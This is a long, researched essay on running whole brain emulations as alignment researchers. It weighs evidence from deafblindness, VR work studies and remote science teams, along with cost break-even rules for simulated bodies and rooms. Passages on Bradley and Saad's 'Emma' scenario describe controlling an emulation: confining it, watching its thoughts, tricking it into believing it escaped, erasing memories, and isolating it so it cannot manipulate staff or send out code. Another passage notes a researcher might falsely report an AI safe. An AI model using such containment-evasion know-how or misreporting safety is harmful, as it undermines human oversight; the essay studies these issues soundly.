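It is even harder to say what deafblindness does to thinking. In *Exploring Mental Functions in Deafblindness*, Dumassais and Wittich (2025) note that there are few standard cognitive tests that deafblind people can take. They combined 147 studies, a survey of 105 professionals, and interviews with 72 deafblind people and carers to find out which mental functions such tests should cover. Sleep, emotion, orientation, higher-level thinking and the experience of self and time came up in all three sources, while attention and memory came up in the studies and interviews. The result is a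 list of functions to measure, so an operator can't use it to estimate how much any of them declines.

Villwock and Grin (2022), in *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*, explain that a child who gets access to a first language very late may never fully master complex grammar. Some of the difficulties of people born deafblind may therefore come from missing language in childhood, whereas an emulated scientist would already have a language and an education. But the brain adapts less to sensory loss in adulthood than in childhood, so the scientist might adjust less well to losing the senses.

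### What touch does for deafblind people

Deafblind people often rely on touch for much of what others see and hear. Some use sign languages that they feel with their hands, and others read Braille. *Beyond the fingertips* describes "haptices", short messages that a companion draws on a person's back, arm or leg. A haptice can mean "laughter" or "angry", so the person learns how others are reacting while the conversation continues. Companions also use them to describe the layout of a room and where people are in it.

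Researchers don't know whether losing other senses sharpens touch. In one small experiment that Villwock and Grin review, six deaf adults noticed changes in a vibration more reliably than six hearing adults. In another, deaf people needed a gap of about 84 milliseconds to notice that two taps on their fingers weren't simultaneous, while hearing people needed about 22. Most studies of deafblind people cover single cases or people who became blind late.

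Losing several senses together can also cause difficulties that losing any one of them alone does not. In *Unique Functional Profiles in Deafblindness*, Billiet, Dumassais and colleagues compared official lists of the difficulties that go with vision loss, hearing loss and deafblindness, and found many that appear only on the deafblind list. So if an emulation copes without smell, without touch and without sound in separate tests, an operator still can't conclude that it would cope without all three at once.

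### A working week in a headset

People who work in virtual reality see and hear roughly what an emulated researcher would in a crude virtual office. Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, had 16 university employees and researchers do their own work in a headset for five eight-hour days and at a physical desk for another five days. Half did the headset week first. Both setups used the same keyboard model, and the virtual screen matched the real one in size, shape and resolution.

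Two more people dropped out on their first day in the headset. One got a migraine and stopped after four hours. The other became anxious, nauseated and disoriented after about two. The 16 who finished gave the headset worse ratings on most measures:

| Measure | Desk | Headset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 34.4 | 46.5 | +35% |
| Frustration | 2.45 | 3.49 | +42% |
| Anxiety | 2.42 | 5.30 | +119% |
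| Eye strain | 1.09 | 1.61 | +48% |
| Well-being | 5.31 | 4.25 | −20% |
| Perceived productivity | 4.89 | 4.11 | −16% |
| Typing speed (words a minute) | 46.9 | 43.1 | −8% |

The paper's summary puts the rise in anxiety at 19%, but the averages in the paper give a rise of 119%, so the summary is probably missing a digit. The productivity figure reflects how productive people felt, and typing speed was the only measure of how much they got done.

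Five people said they got used to the headset, and eye strain fell faster over the week in virtual reality than at the desk. But *Hold Tight* (2024), which analysed video recordings of the same participants, found that their adaptations didn't close the gap between the headset and the desk.

That week-long study was still the longest controlled one in 2025. That year, *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild* (Biener, Winston and colleagues, 2025) reported interviews with ten people who had used Apple's Vision Pro headset regularly for at least six months. They had got used to it, and some said it made them more productive. But they were enthusiasts who had kept using an expensive device, so the sample leaves out people who tried it and gave up. They could also take the headset off whenever they liked, or let the real room show through.

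### Harm from the headset and harm from the surroundings

An emulation wouldn't wear a headset, so much of the harm in the 2022 study wouldn't apply to it. Eleven of the 16 participants complained about comfort, mostly the headset's weight and its pressure on the face. Others had dry eyes or a stiff neck. One worked very well for 45 minutes but then had a headache for three hours. Three people preferred the desk because it offered the same thing without drawbacks such as the heavy headset.

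Nausea is harder to classify. People often feel sick in virtual reality when what they see doesn't match the signals from their inner ears. An emulation's inner ears would be simulated, so the operator could make the two match with very little computing. If the operator held the balance signals constant to save that computing, the mismatch would return every time the researcher turned their head, and the researcher couldn't stop it by taking off a headset.

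Nine people liked being cut off from the real room because it helped them concentrate, but three found it a bit scary because they couldn't see whether anyone was nearby. Most of that fear should disappear for an emulation, which has no real room around the virtual one. Others missed writing on paper, or walking around and talking to colleagues, which a virtual office could offer. Two people were amazed by how detailed the real world was when they took the headset off. They had worked without that detail all week, but an emulated researcher might have to do so for years.

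A plain room isn't necessarily worse for work than a beautiful one. Biener and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred natural scenery but were more productive in an office-like setting, which fits Hanson's view that offices mustn't be too distracting. The week-long study can't show how much the surroundings matter, because it changed the headset and the surroundings together. A better test would put everyone in the same headset for several weeks and give half of them a much richer office.

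Even a very small loss of productivity could outweigh the savings from removing the interface. If only a hundredth of the 16% fall in perceived productivity came from the surroundings and reflected a real fall in output, the operator would lose 0.16% of output. If the interface takes 0.08% of the computing, deleting all of it would save only about half that percentage.

### Doing research with distant colleagues

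A researcher on a text link could be comfortable and still have fewer original ideas, because it would be hard to think with colleagues outside. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; final version 2023) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million scientific papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020.

The researchers measured how far each paper changed its field from later citations. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if they usually cite both. Scores run from −1 (developing) to 1 (disruptive). Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 human genome paper, which Watson also co-wrote, scores −0.017.

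The share of papers with a score above zero was 28% for teams in one place and 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%. Much of that gap reflects differences between the teams. After Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size, the individual authors and several other factors, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5% for papers, and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents. Papers by distant teams nevertheless collected more citations in their first five years.

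The division of labour changed more. The researchers used nearly 90,000 statements of who did what to compare the same scientists in local and distant teams. A scientist's chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% in local teams to 51% in distant ones, while their chance of performing experiments barely changed. Distance also separated junior people from senior ones. A large citation gap between two authors made them much less likely to develop an idea together in distant teams, but made almost no difference in local teams.

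Choosing what to work on is the part of research that distant colleagues are least likely to share in, which may be partly because of who gets invited. A team that needs one particular measurement may ask a laboratory in another country to do it, and nobody expects that laboratory to choose the question. Even so, the pattern is awkward for a project that runs emulated scientists on a text link, because choosing what to work on is one of the few things they might do better than AI agents.

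An operator could avoid this by running the whole team together. Emulated colleagues in one virtual office could talk over lunch or argue at a whiteboard, and only their contact with the outside would be remote. Nobody knows whether sharing a simulated room works as well as sharing a city. But this study gives some support to the critics who thought Christiano's boxed person would need colleagues.

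### What carries over to a text link and to bare text

The people with paralysis are the most useful guide to working over a text link. Their experience suggests that a slow written channel needn't make someone unhappy or unable to do a demanding job, provided their surroundings are rich enough. A researcher on a text link would also have the advantage of being able to walk around the room. The operator would still have to supply a room that didn't make the researcher ill, put colleagues in it if the work called for new ideas, and regularly ask how the researcher felt.

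That evidence gives almost no support to a text-only interface. The locked-in people and the implant user could see and hear, the office workers in headsets still had real chairs, lunch breaks and evenings at home, and the scientists in distant teams had ordinary lives. Deafblind people come closest to the emulated researcher's situation, and their higher rates of distress are a reason for caution, even if poor support and danger explain part of that distress. They also have touch, smell, taste, balance and signals from inside the body, most or all of which a text-only interface would remove. The researcher would have the advantage of reading at normal speed, since the simulated eyes would still work on text.

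Deafblind scholars who read and write all day on a Braille display might be the best people to ask. Their work already reaches them as text, and they could say how much they depend on what they do and feel between documents. If they said they could hardly work without a walk, a meal or a hand on the shoulder, an operator would have a good reason to keep the simulated room.

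## Whether cost pressure would push operators to surroundings that are too crude

An operator who cared only about money would still keep the simulated room if the work lost by removing it were worth more than the hardware savings. The break-even point is simple to calculate, but it is harder to say whether real operators would stop there. Nobody has run an emulated researcher, so the evidence consists of economic arguments, including a long dispute between Hanson and Caplan, and the history of people who paid for human workers' living quarters.

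### The break-even rule

Suppose an operator has a fixed budget *M*. One brain costs *B* to run and its body and world cost *E*, so the budget pays for *M*/(*B* + *E*) researchers. Without the body and world, it would pay for *M*/*B*. If each stripped-down researcher loses a fraction *L* of their useful output, the larger group gets more done only when

(1 − *L*)/*B* > 1/(*B* + *E*)

which rearranges to

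*L* < *E*/(*B* + *E*)

Removing the interface saves money only if the fraction of useful output lost is smaller than the interface's share of the compute cost. Hanson applies the same reasoning to an improvement when discussing an extra 0.1% spent on virtual reality.

| Interface share | Extra researchers per 1,000 if the operator removes it | Loss per eight-hour day that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
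| 0.04% | 0.4 | 12 seconds |
| 1% | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 5% | 53 | 24 minutes |
| 33% | 500 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

These figures overstate the gain from removal for two reasons. Some of the body has to stay, so the operator can't save all of *E*. The rule also assumes that 1,500 researchers produce 1.5 times as much as 1,000, which is optimistic for research. If doubling a team raised its output by only 41%, an operator with a 33% share would lose by stripping the interface if doing so cut output per researcher by more than about 18%.

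### When the brain costs $40,000 an hour

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running an emulated brain at about $40,000 an hour, with processors at $2 an hour each. A body and a convincing world might take 500 TFLOP/s. Each processor can do 67 TFLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic, so eight at full speed could supply that for $16 an hour, or about 0.04% of the total. If the researcher lost even 1.5 seconds of work an hour without the body and world, the operator would gain nothing by removing them. If the processors ran at half speed, the job would take sixteen, and the break-even loss would be about three seconds an hour.

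Over a year, the operator would save about $140,000 on a bill of $350 million. Someone would have to check the researcher for signs of harm, and paying for that could easily use up the saving. At $200 an hour for a senior person, it would take only one hour of checking for every twelve and a half hours of running.

Designing the interface could cost much more than running it. If 50 engineers at $200 an hour each spent a 2,000-hour year getting the body and the room right, their work would cost $20 million. That is about 0.3% of the first year's costs for an operator with 20 emulations, but more than 5% for an operator with one. A small project therefore has a much stronger reason to economise on engineers than on computing, and might start its researcher in an unfinished room.

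### When the emulation is distilled

A distilled emulation's interface share might be one third. Removal would then pay unless output fell by more than a third.

Some of the harm seen in living people would be too small to deter an operator trying to cut compute costs. The office workers who spent a week in headsets felt 16% less productive, and the compute savings could still outweigh a loss of that size. But the McGill students who couldn't keep their minds on a problem probably lost more than a third of their productivity.

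But the operator could also choose something between a convincing world and bare text. Cutting the interface to a tenth of its size would leave a plain office, and a budget for 1,000 researchers with convincing surroundings would then cover about 1,429. Switching to bare text would add only 71 more, and would be worthwhile only if output per researcher fell by less than a further 5%. Even if the brain is cheap to run, then, the operator would get most of the financial benefit by moving to a plain office.

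### Crude surroundings that save no computing

Operators might also provide bad surroundings for reasons other than saving compute. They might be in a hurry, not know which bodily signals matter, or want to keep the emulation isolated. For example, leaving out a hormone because nobody knew it affected mood would save almost no compute but would still affect the researcher's mood.

The break-even rule doesn't protect against crude surroundings that result from haste, ignorance or a wish for isolation, because the operator isn't weighing a saving against a loss. Cheaper hardware wouldn't help either. An operator in a hurry needs more time or a ready-made interface, one who doesn't know which surroundings are too crude needs research, and one who wants isolation needs a way to get it without making the surroundings worse.

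### Losses too small to see

An operator who did want to apply the rule would have to measure *L*, and could try by running identical copies with and without the interface. Suppose the copies' output on the same task typically varies by half its average, an invented but plausible figure for research. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third fall at the usual standard of evidence, the operator would need about 35 copies in each group, and to detect a 0.04% fall, about 25 million in each. The memo estimates that all the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations.

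When the brain is expensive to run, no practical experiment could show that stripping down the interface saves money overall, so a sensible operator would leave the room alone. A manager under pressure to cut costs might strip it down anyway, because the bill shows the $16 but not the seconds of work lost. A manager could make this mistake however small the room's share of the cost, though few would try to save $16 out of $40,016.

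Shares of 1% to 5% may be more dangerous. They are large enough for an accountant to notice, but detecting a fall in output of the same percentage would take about 1,600 copies in each group at 5% and 39,000 at 1%. Even a trial of that size could count only results such as finished proofs and working programs, and it may take years to tell whether a researcher has picked a good direction.

### How Skylab got its window

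NASA had much the same argument over Skylab, the American space station where crews would live for up to three months. *Living and Working in Space*, a history of the programme, describes how the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the living quarters, resisted improving them because of the cost and the schedule. George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, inspected a mock-up in 1967 and thought nobody could have lived in it for more than two months. At his suggestion, NASA brought in the industrial designer Raymond Loewy.

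Loewy wanted a large window on Skylab. At a meeting in October 1969, Marshall's programme manager, Lee Belew, objected that it would cost too much, weaken the structure and take too long to develop, and that the mission didn't need it. Nobody could refute him, but Loewy said leaving it out was unthinkable, and Mueller told Belew to put it in. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Making Skylab Human-Friendly*, the station eventually had six windows, which the astronauts rated "spectacular".

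Belew could estimate the cost of the window, but its supporters couldn't assign a monetary value to the view. At a review in 1970, headquarters officials admitted that living conditions were unusually hard to quantify. The window survived because a senior person was willing to overrule the calculation, and emulated researchers might also need someone with the authority to approve better surroundings whose benefits are hard to measure.

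But the engineers at Marshall had a reasonable case. In 1969 six men drifted in the Gulf Stream for a month in a small research submarine, the *Ben Franklin*. One Marshall branch chief argued that they were uncomfortable because money was short, and that the mission succeeded anyway. NASA never flew a bare Skylab for comparison, so nobody knows whether the window improved anyone's work.

Comfort also made up a far larger share of NASA's costs than it would for an operator running a $40,000-an-hour brain. Every improvement to Skylab took up engineers' time, and many added weight. Skylab is more comparable to the months before an emulation starts, when engineers who are behind schedule might be asked to add a working sense of smell.

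### Savings this year and harm later

The rule could fail if damage takes years to appear, even if the operator measures output perfectly. A manager who has to stay within this year's budget will count the hardware savings now and leave a decline in the third year for somebody else to deal with.

*Space Station* (2002), by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, describes how NASA responded when the International Space Station's estimated cost rose by almost $5 billion. NASA postponed the habitation module and a vehicle for bringing the crew home, and cut the planned crew from seven to three. Maintaining the station took at least two and a half people, so planned research time fell from more than 100 hours a week to a minimum of 20, which NASA hadn't yet reached. A 57% cut in crew had reduced research time by at least 80%. GAO reports that cost analysts thought NASA's habit of managing to annual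 budgets was perhaps the biggest cause of the cost growth.

Research suffered because there were fewer people to do it, not because the remaining ones were miserable. We can therefore learn about budgets from this case, but nothing about the effects of living in a cramped station.

*The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's short review of the economic literature, describes a much grimmer precedent. Hanson found that owners often worked enslaved people to death because they thought only of the short term. Distant ownership made this worse, since local managers' rewards depended more on immediate production.

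Operators who budget only for the short term are mainly a threat to emulations whose interface uses a large share of the compute, because removing an interface that uses 0.04% would barely help an operator get through the year. They could also postpone a large one-off expense such as designing the interface, as NASA postponed its module. An operator who noticed the harm later could restart the researcher from an earlier saved state, but the researcher would lose everything they had learned since.

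### Copies that end before the harm appears

If damage takes days to appear, an operator could keep it from affecting the work by using short-lived copies. This doesn't break the rule, because the work doesn't suffer. But if the brain is expensive to run, removing the interface for an eight-hour job would save $128 out of about $320,000, which hardly justifies checking whether it is safe. The practice would save much only if the interface made up a large share of the compute cost.

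An operator might profit more by copying people when they are fresh. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that makes an emulation, Emma, and avoids paying for sleep by repeatedly returning her to earlier, more productive states. For many bureaucratic tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

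The holiday would cost very little per copy. Two weeks in a convincing resort, at $40,000 an hour, would cost about $13.4 million. If the operator then starts 10,000 copies from the original's state at the end of the holiday, each copy's share is about $1,340, or 0.4% of the cost of an eight-hour job. An operator could therefore pay for excellent surroundings once and put every copy to work in poor ones, where each would remember a holiday that only the original had experienced.

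### Choosing people who don't mind

Caplan's main objection to Hanson was that owners wouldn't need to please emulations, because they would choose people who were easy to please. The whole forecast, Caplan (2016) wrote, depends on which people get emulated. In a July post, Caplan (2016) set out the argument in steps:

1. Most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either.
2. The humans who make emulations would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and would act out of self-interest.
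3. Employers could pick docile people, then run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out how much they can do.
4. Employers could hold every later copy to that standard by threatening it with horrible pain.

Caplan concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He considers this a good outcome because he thinks emulations probably wouldn't be conscious.

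Hanson doubts that docility is so valuable. He reviewed the literature and found little emphasis on it, either in choosing employees today or in choosing slaves in the past. In personality research, docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but it correlates more strongly with neuroticism, which doesn't help. It also correlates with being less open to new ideas, which seems a bad trait in a researcher. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than today's workers, but finds the extreme version implausible.

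The break-even rule gives the largest loss of ability an operator could accept. If the interface share is one third, someone who works happily on bare text is the better choice even if they are up to a third less productive than a rival who needs a room. Hanson notes that a single productive emulation willing to do a job could be copied to fill a whole sector, so the operator would need to find only one such person. If the share is 0.04%, that person can be at most 0.04% less productive, a difference too small for any hiring test to detect. Choosing people because they can do without a room therefore makes sense only when the share is large.

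Operators might still end up with people who tolerate crude surroundings by accident, for instance by preferring candidates who don't complain. NASA's astronauts were tolerant in this way. Frank Borman said that he and James Lovell got through 14 days in the tiny Gemini 7 capsule on sheer motivation. Skylab's astronauts were rather scornful of the fuss over colour schemes, and Marshall's engineers concluded that such things didn't matter. Chris Kraft, the deputy director of NASA's centre in Houston, thought that astronauts shouldn't have the last word on living quarters because they were "too prone to accept a make-shift situation". An operator whose researchers don't complain could likewise miss a real problem, even if the interface accounts for only a small share of the compute cost.

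### Whether threats would work on researchers

The owners Caplan imagines would use bleak surroundings to punish emulations, not to save computing. Caplan asks why an emulation's creators wouldn't motivate it with the threat of hunger, exhaustion, sickness or grime. Simulating a grimy floor takes about as much computing as simulating a clean one, so owners could do this whatever share of the computing went to the interface. But the threat works only on workers who have something to lose, so even a ruthless owner would need to provide decent rooms for those who performed well.

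Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work, and that employers who want creativity or careful thought mostly motivate people in other ways. Caplan (2016) answered that the research behind this covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives.

It's a strong example, but Stalin could tell whether the scientists had succeeded by testing the bomb. Alignment research often has no such test. A frightened researcher might find it safer to report that an AI system is fine than to admit being unsure.

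Caplan's own reasoning supports this. He argues that harsh quotas work badly when owners can't measure what people are capable of, because the owners end up punishing people already doing their best. This is how Caplan (2016) explains why enslaved artisans were treated better. He expects employers to have excellent information about emulations, since they could test copies. But Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, reads the literature on organisations as showing that performance is much harder to measure than Caplan expects.

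One commenter on Caplan's July post thought the tests would be informative only if tasks stayed much the same for long periods. Research tasks change, and an operator who could specify them well enough for such tests would probably give them to an AI system. So the difficulty of measuring research can hide the damage a poor room does to emulated researchers, but it also makes ruling them by fear less profitable.

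Hanson also objects, in *Caplan Debate Status*, that because the early scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or go to their deaths unwillingly. That should protect the first copies of a scientist with other options. It gives less protection to a copy started twenty years later, when the operator no longer needs anyone's consent, and Hanson admits that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery won't change.

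### Races between operators

Competition adds pressure when the interface accounts for a large share of the compute cost. If one operator strips down the interfaces of its distilled researchers and can then run 50% more of them for the same money, its rivals may feel they have to follow. If the interface's share is 0.04%, the operator gains only four extra researchers for every 10,000, which a rival can safely ignore.

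But haste could also lead operators to use crude surroundings, whatever share of the compute cost the surroundings make up. An operator who starts three months early with a half-finished simulated body may beat a more careful rival, even if the finished body would have cost almost nothing to run.

Bradley and Saad consider a company that defends its treatment of Emma by saying that a less ethical rival would otherwise win. They accept that the ethics of technological races are difficult, but point out that if every company acts on this excuse, they create the race they all fear. They also think the leading company has a special duty not to make things worse. Operators could address the narrower problem of crude surroundings by sharing one well-tested interface, which would remove a reason for haste without asking anyone to slow down.

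### Misery that costs the operator nothing

The break-even rule includes only useful output, so a researcher's misery doesn't affect the calculation unless it reduces that output. An operator could follow the rule perfectly and still keep researchers in very unpleasant surroundings.

Bradley and Saad expect market pressure to make this problem worse for emulations and other AI systems, as it does for cattle. A farmer can give a cow a good life before killing it, but many people prefer cheaper meat from cows that had no such life.

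The cheap-meat argument is convincing only if the interface accounts for a large share of the cost of running a researcher. A buyer choosing between a stripped-down researcher and a comfortable one might well take the cheaper if the difference were a third of the price. If the prices were $40,000 and $40,016 an hour, even a slight preference for decent treatment, or a minor legal risk, would be enough to make the buyer choose the comfortable one. A commenter on Hanson's review made the same point about forced labour, saying that buyers would find it easy to choose between its products at $100 and free workers' products at $101.

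Neglect could leave an emulation in discomfort even though nobody would make money from it, because nobody would be paid to find the problem. Bradley and Saad warn that the company running Emma, the emulation in their example, has a reason to prevent her from appearing to suffer, even if she still suffers. It might be easier to train an emulation not to complain than to find out why its virtual hands feel wrong.

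At these prices, uncertainty about whether emulations can feel anything is a weak excuse for crude surroundings. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has morally important interests at 50% or more. They think it unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter at least as much as an ordinary person's below 1%. If a convincing world costs $16 an hour, the operator spends $32 per expected hour of improved conscious life at a 50% chance, and $1,600 at a 1% chance. Even $1,600 is only 4% of what the operator pays to run the brain.

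### Isolation for the sake of safety

Much of what happens to Emma has nothing to do with saving money. Bradley and Saad argue that making an emulation safe conflicts directly with treating it well. To check Emma's values, her makers confine her to secure virtual environments, watch her thoughts, erase her memory when she makes a bad choice, and test whether her goals survive betrayal and bereavement. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this probably wrongs her, including deception, confinement and destroying unwanted copies, and none of the ten depends on the interface share.

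Some of these tests would need better surroundings. Emma's makers often trick her into thinking that she has escaped into the real world, to see what she does. The trick works only if the simulation convinces her, so an operator who runs tests like this has to build a convincing one anyway and could let the researcher live in it between tests.

The need to isolate an emulation could push an operator toward cruder surroundings. An operator who fears that it will manipulate the staff or send out code may want to let only text through, but the researcher can still have a simulated room to live in. Removing the room as well has no obvious security benefit, because the objects in it can't carry messages out.

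Bradley and Saad's objection to confinement still applies if the room is good. They point out that we think it wrong to imprison innocent people, however much freedom they have inside the prison. They also don't think Emma's consent would help much, because the company would have to deceive her for its tests and shape her values before she could agree to anything.

An emulated researcher copied from one adult would be in a somewhat better position than Emma, who starts as an average of thousands of scanned brains and goes through the equivalent of millions of years of confused mental activity before she can think clearly. The scientist could read the plans, ask about the room and agree before the scan. That consent would still be limited, because the scientist couldn't know what living there would feel like and might change their mind after waking up.

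### When the product is trustworthy judgement

An operator who wants safer AI needs reliable judgement from its emulated researchers as well as written output. A researcher with a stripped-down interface might produce as many pages as before but become slightly more resentful, or too eager to finish. An operator who measured output only by the page would not notice these changes.

The rule can include the risk that removing the interface makes a year's conclusions unusable. If the brain costs $350 million, increasing that risk by one in 2,500 would cancel the $140,000 saved. The operator could hardly be confident that any change to a person's living conditions would add less risk than that, let alone one as drastic as taking away the room.

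With a distilled emulation, a saving of one third could justify a much larger risk, but only if the worst result is wasted work. If a bad judgement leads people to release an AI system they should have held back, the damage could far exceed the research budget. If the damage were ten times the budget, raising the chance of such a mistake by one in 30 would cancel the saving. An operator using distilled researchers to count errors in old code could reasonably accept that risk, but one asking them whether a powerful AI is safe to release should probably pay to simulate the room.

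## Designs between a text terminal and a full simulated world

An operator could simulate a room without simulating every detail in it. It could render in detail only what the researcher is looking at, put many researchers in one building, simulate most of the body with simple rules, or save detailed scenery for rest hours. It could also use copies that spend only a few hours in sparse surroundings. Measurements from headsets and video games show how much computing some of these methods save, and Hanson describes others in his forecasts, but nobody has tried any of them on an emulated person.

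### Drawing finely only where the eyes point

Human sight is sharpest within the central 5 degrees and tapers off to around 17 degrees, according to *Hybrid Foveated Path Tracing with Peripheral Gaussians for Immersive Anatomy* (Kleinbeck, Theelke and colleagues, 2026). Foveated rendering, named after the fovea at the centre of the retina, exploits this by drawing the area around the point of gaze in full detail and everything else coarsely.

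*GazeProphetV2* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which this method cut the rendering load by 50% to 70%. HardverFokusz.hu's *Megérkezett a foveális renderelés a DLSS 5-höz* (2026) describes an add-on for DLSS 5, NVIDIA software that passes each frame of a game through an AI model. The add-on keeps 71% of the pixels, with full detail at the centre of the screen. It raised one game from 49 to 80 frames a second on the same graphics card, so each frame took 39% less time.

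An operator might also have an AI model generate the surroundings as video. *Foveated Diffusion* (Chao, Yariv et al., 2026) adapted such models to mix fine patches with coarse ones that each cover the area of four fine patches. If a tenth of the picture is fine, the model handles about a third as many patches as it would if the whole picture were fine. The method generated images up to twice as fast and video up to four times as fast, with no loss of quality that viewers could see.

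Another way to save compute is to redraw the edges of the view less often. Flöter, Geringer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foveated Frame Rate Reduction in Virtual Reality for Head-Mounted Displays*, tested this on 15 people and cut the pixels drawn by up to 63.6% without making them uncomfortable. Some noticed glitches, especially while following a moving object. Slowing only the outermost region still saved 42%, and people looking at a fixed point mostly noticed nothing. Each session lasted less than an hour, so an operator housing someone for years should probably choose the milder setting.

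Headsets gain less from foveated rendering than an emulation could, because they have to film the eyes and work out where they point. Ning, Charbonneau and colleagues measured a delay of 46 to 57 milliseconds on Meta's Quest Pro headset in *Save GPU with Eye Tracked Foveated Rendering*. UploadVR notes that a twentyfold saving would require perfect eye tracking with no delay, a very high refresh rate and software good enough to hide the flicker. Tracking errors also require a larger sharp zone. By the geometry in *A3FR* (2025), an uncertainty of three degrees adds about 40% to the area of a zone with an 18-degree radius. An emulation's operator can read the direction of gaze straight from the body simulation, and could even calculate from the motor command where the eyes will land.

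The savings could matter even for a brain that takes a lot of compute, if the standard of realism is high enough. McGuigan's estimate assumed 30 frames a second, but Flöter and colleagues cite 1,800 for a display that fully matches human vision. At that rate, McGuigan's scene would take about 31,000 TFLOP/s, or 5% of the emulation's total under the memo's central estimate for the brain. Drawing only a fifth as much would cut this to about 1%. An emulation may not need 1,800 frames a second, though, since the operator could calculate the light that each receptor collects over several milliseconds.

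A plain office gains less from the technique. Meta warns developers that in simple scenes, the fixed overhead of a basic version can exceed what it saves. Reusing objects may help more. *Optimizing Performance for Android XR with Unity* (Hopkins, 2025) gives the example of a forest of 200 identical trees, which a graphics chip can draw with five to ten instructions instead of 200. An office full of identical desks would benefit too.

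Hopkins also warns that late frames can make people in headsets ill. The operator can spare an emulated person this by pausing the brain simulation until each picture is ready. But buying a few spare graphics cards would be better, because slowing a brain that runs on 20,000 processors by 1% wastes the equivalent of 200 processors, while the whole interface needs about nine cards.

### One building for many researchers

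Sandberg and Bostrom propose a single physics engine that tracks objects and collisions, with a separate program to produce the raw signals for each sense. Everyone inside could share the physics engine and the stored model of the building, but each person would still need their own view, sounds, touch and body.

If *S* is the computing that everyone can share, *P* is what each person needs separately, and *n* people use the building, the computing per person is *P* + *S*/*n*. Suppose an interface needs 500 TFLOP/s, of which 100 can be shared. Ten people then need 410 TFLOP/s each, a saving of 18%, and the saving stays below 20% however many people use the building.

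Company is a better reason for emulated researchers to share an environment than saving compute. But researchers who share one have to run at the same speed, and Hanson calculates that at 1,000 times human speed the computers running them must be within 15 kilometres of one another. If the operator restores one researcher from an earlier saved state, the others will remember events that this researcher doesn't.

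### Simple rules for breathing, heartbeat and posture

A constant heartbeat ignores fear, and so does a recorded one. A simple rule can respond to it. For example, the simulated heart rate could move towards a target at a speed proportional to the gap:

change in rate per second = (target − rate) / 10

The target heart rate might be 60 beats a minute at rest, plus amounts for exertion and fear, which the software would read from the brain model's outgoing commands. If bad news raised the target to 100, the simulated rate would reach about 85 after ten seconds. Real hearts are more complicated, but an operator could add terms where tests showed they mattered.

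A hundred such rules, each taking ten operations and running a thousand times a second, would need a million FLOP/s. That is a hundred-millionth of the estimate for realistic muscles, so replacing the rules with recordings would save almost nothing. Recorded breathing would also be wrong whenever the researcher sighed, spoke or held their breath. Recordings are safer for things the researcher can't influence, such as rain on the window.

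The operator could simulate warmth by giving each object a temperature. The muscles are the only part of the body worth simplifying to save computing. But Sandberg and Bostrom warn that even standing and walking may need fairly complex models, because mechanics and nerve signals interact closely. If the operator simplified the muscles too far, the researcher might be comfortable only when seated.

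### A plain office and somewhere better to rest

Hanson expects emulations to have plain offices and splendid leisure worlds, which would also limit the hours when the operator has to simulate fine detail. Suppose a researcher works for 12 hours, rests for four and sleeps for eight. If the office and bedroom need a tenth as much computing as the leisure world, the average over the day is a quarter of what simulating the leisure world around the clock would need.

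For an emulation whose brain takes a lot of compute to run, this saves a trivial fraction of the total compute. It matters much more for a distilled emulation. The following figures assume two chips for the distilled brain, nine graphics cards for a convincing world, and a total of 20,000 chips and cards. They also assume that researchers rest at different times so they can share the cards.

| Surroundings | Researchers |
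|---|---|
| Convincing world all day | 1,800 |
| The same world, with gaze-based drawing cutting nine cards to five | 2,900 |
| Plain office, convincing world for leisure | 4,700 |
| Plain office, simpler leisure world using two cards | 6,500 |
| Plain office only | 6,900 |
| No body or surroundings | 10,000 |

Judged on output alone, adding the convincing leisure world to the plain office would be worthwhile only if it made each researcher at least 47% more productive. The simpler leisure world would need to raise output by only 6%. A garden with the quality of a good video game, where people could meet and walk, therefore looks like a better choice than a flawless copy of a real garden.

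No study of confined people has directly tested combining a sparse office with a varied place to rest. The office workers who spent a week in headsets went home every evening, and the Mars-500 crew had no more varied place to go during their 17 months of confinement. A varied place to rest might keep people well, or it might make the office feel worse by comparison.

### Copies that work for a few hours

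Hanson calls short-lived copies "spurs". He expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy, with many of their tasks taking about an hour. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said that most emulations would be copies of this kind, lasting only a few hours. An operator could use them like this:

1. The original lives in good surroundings, studies the problem, sleeps and agrees to the plan.
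2. The operator saves the original's state and checks it for signs of strain.
3. A copy starts from that state in a bare office and begins the task.
4. After a few hours the copy writes down its results, and the operator ends it or archives it.

The next copy starts from the same rested state, so no copy spends a second day in the bare office. Studies of short restriction are fairly reassuring, and in longer studies much of the harm took days or months to develop. Checking the saved state also protects every copy made from it. But if the original was already slightly depressed and the check missed it, every copy will be slightly depressed too.

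Starting afresh would also keep a short-lived copy from getting used to the place, whereas some of the office workers in headsets did so during their week.

The larger drawback is that the copies don't learn from their work. Hanson treats this as a tradeoff for avoiding the expense of rest. Notes can pass on a result or a list of failed approaches, but probably not the feel for a problem that someone gets from struggling with it for a month.

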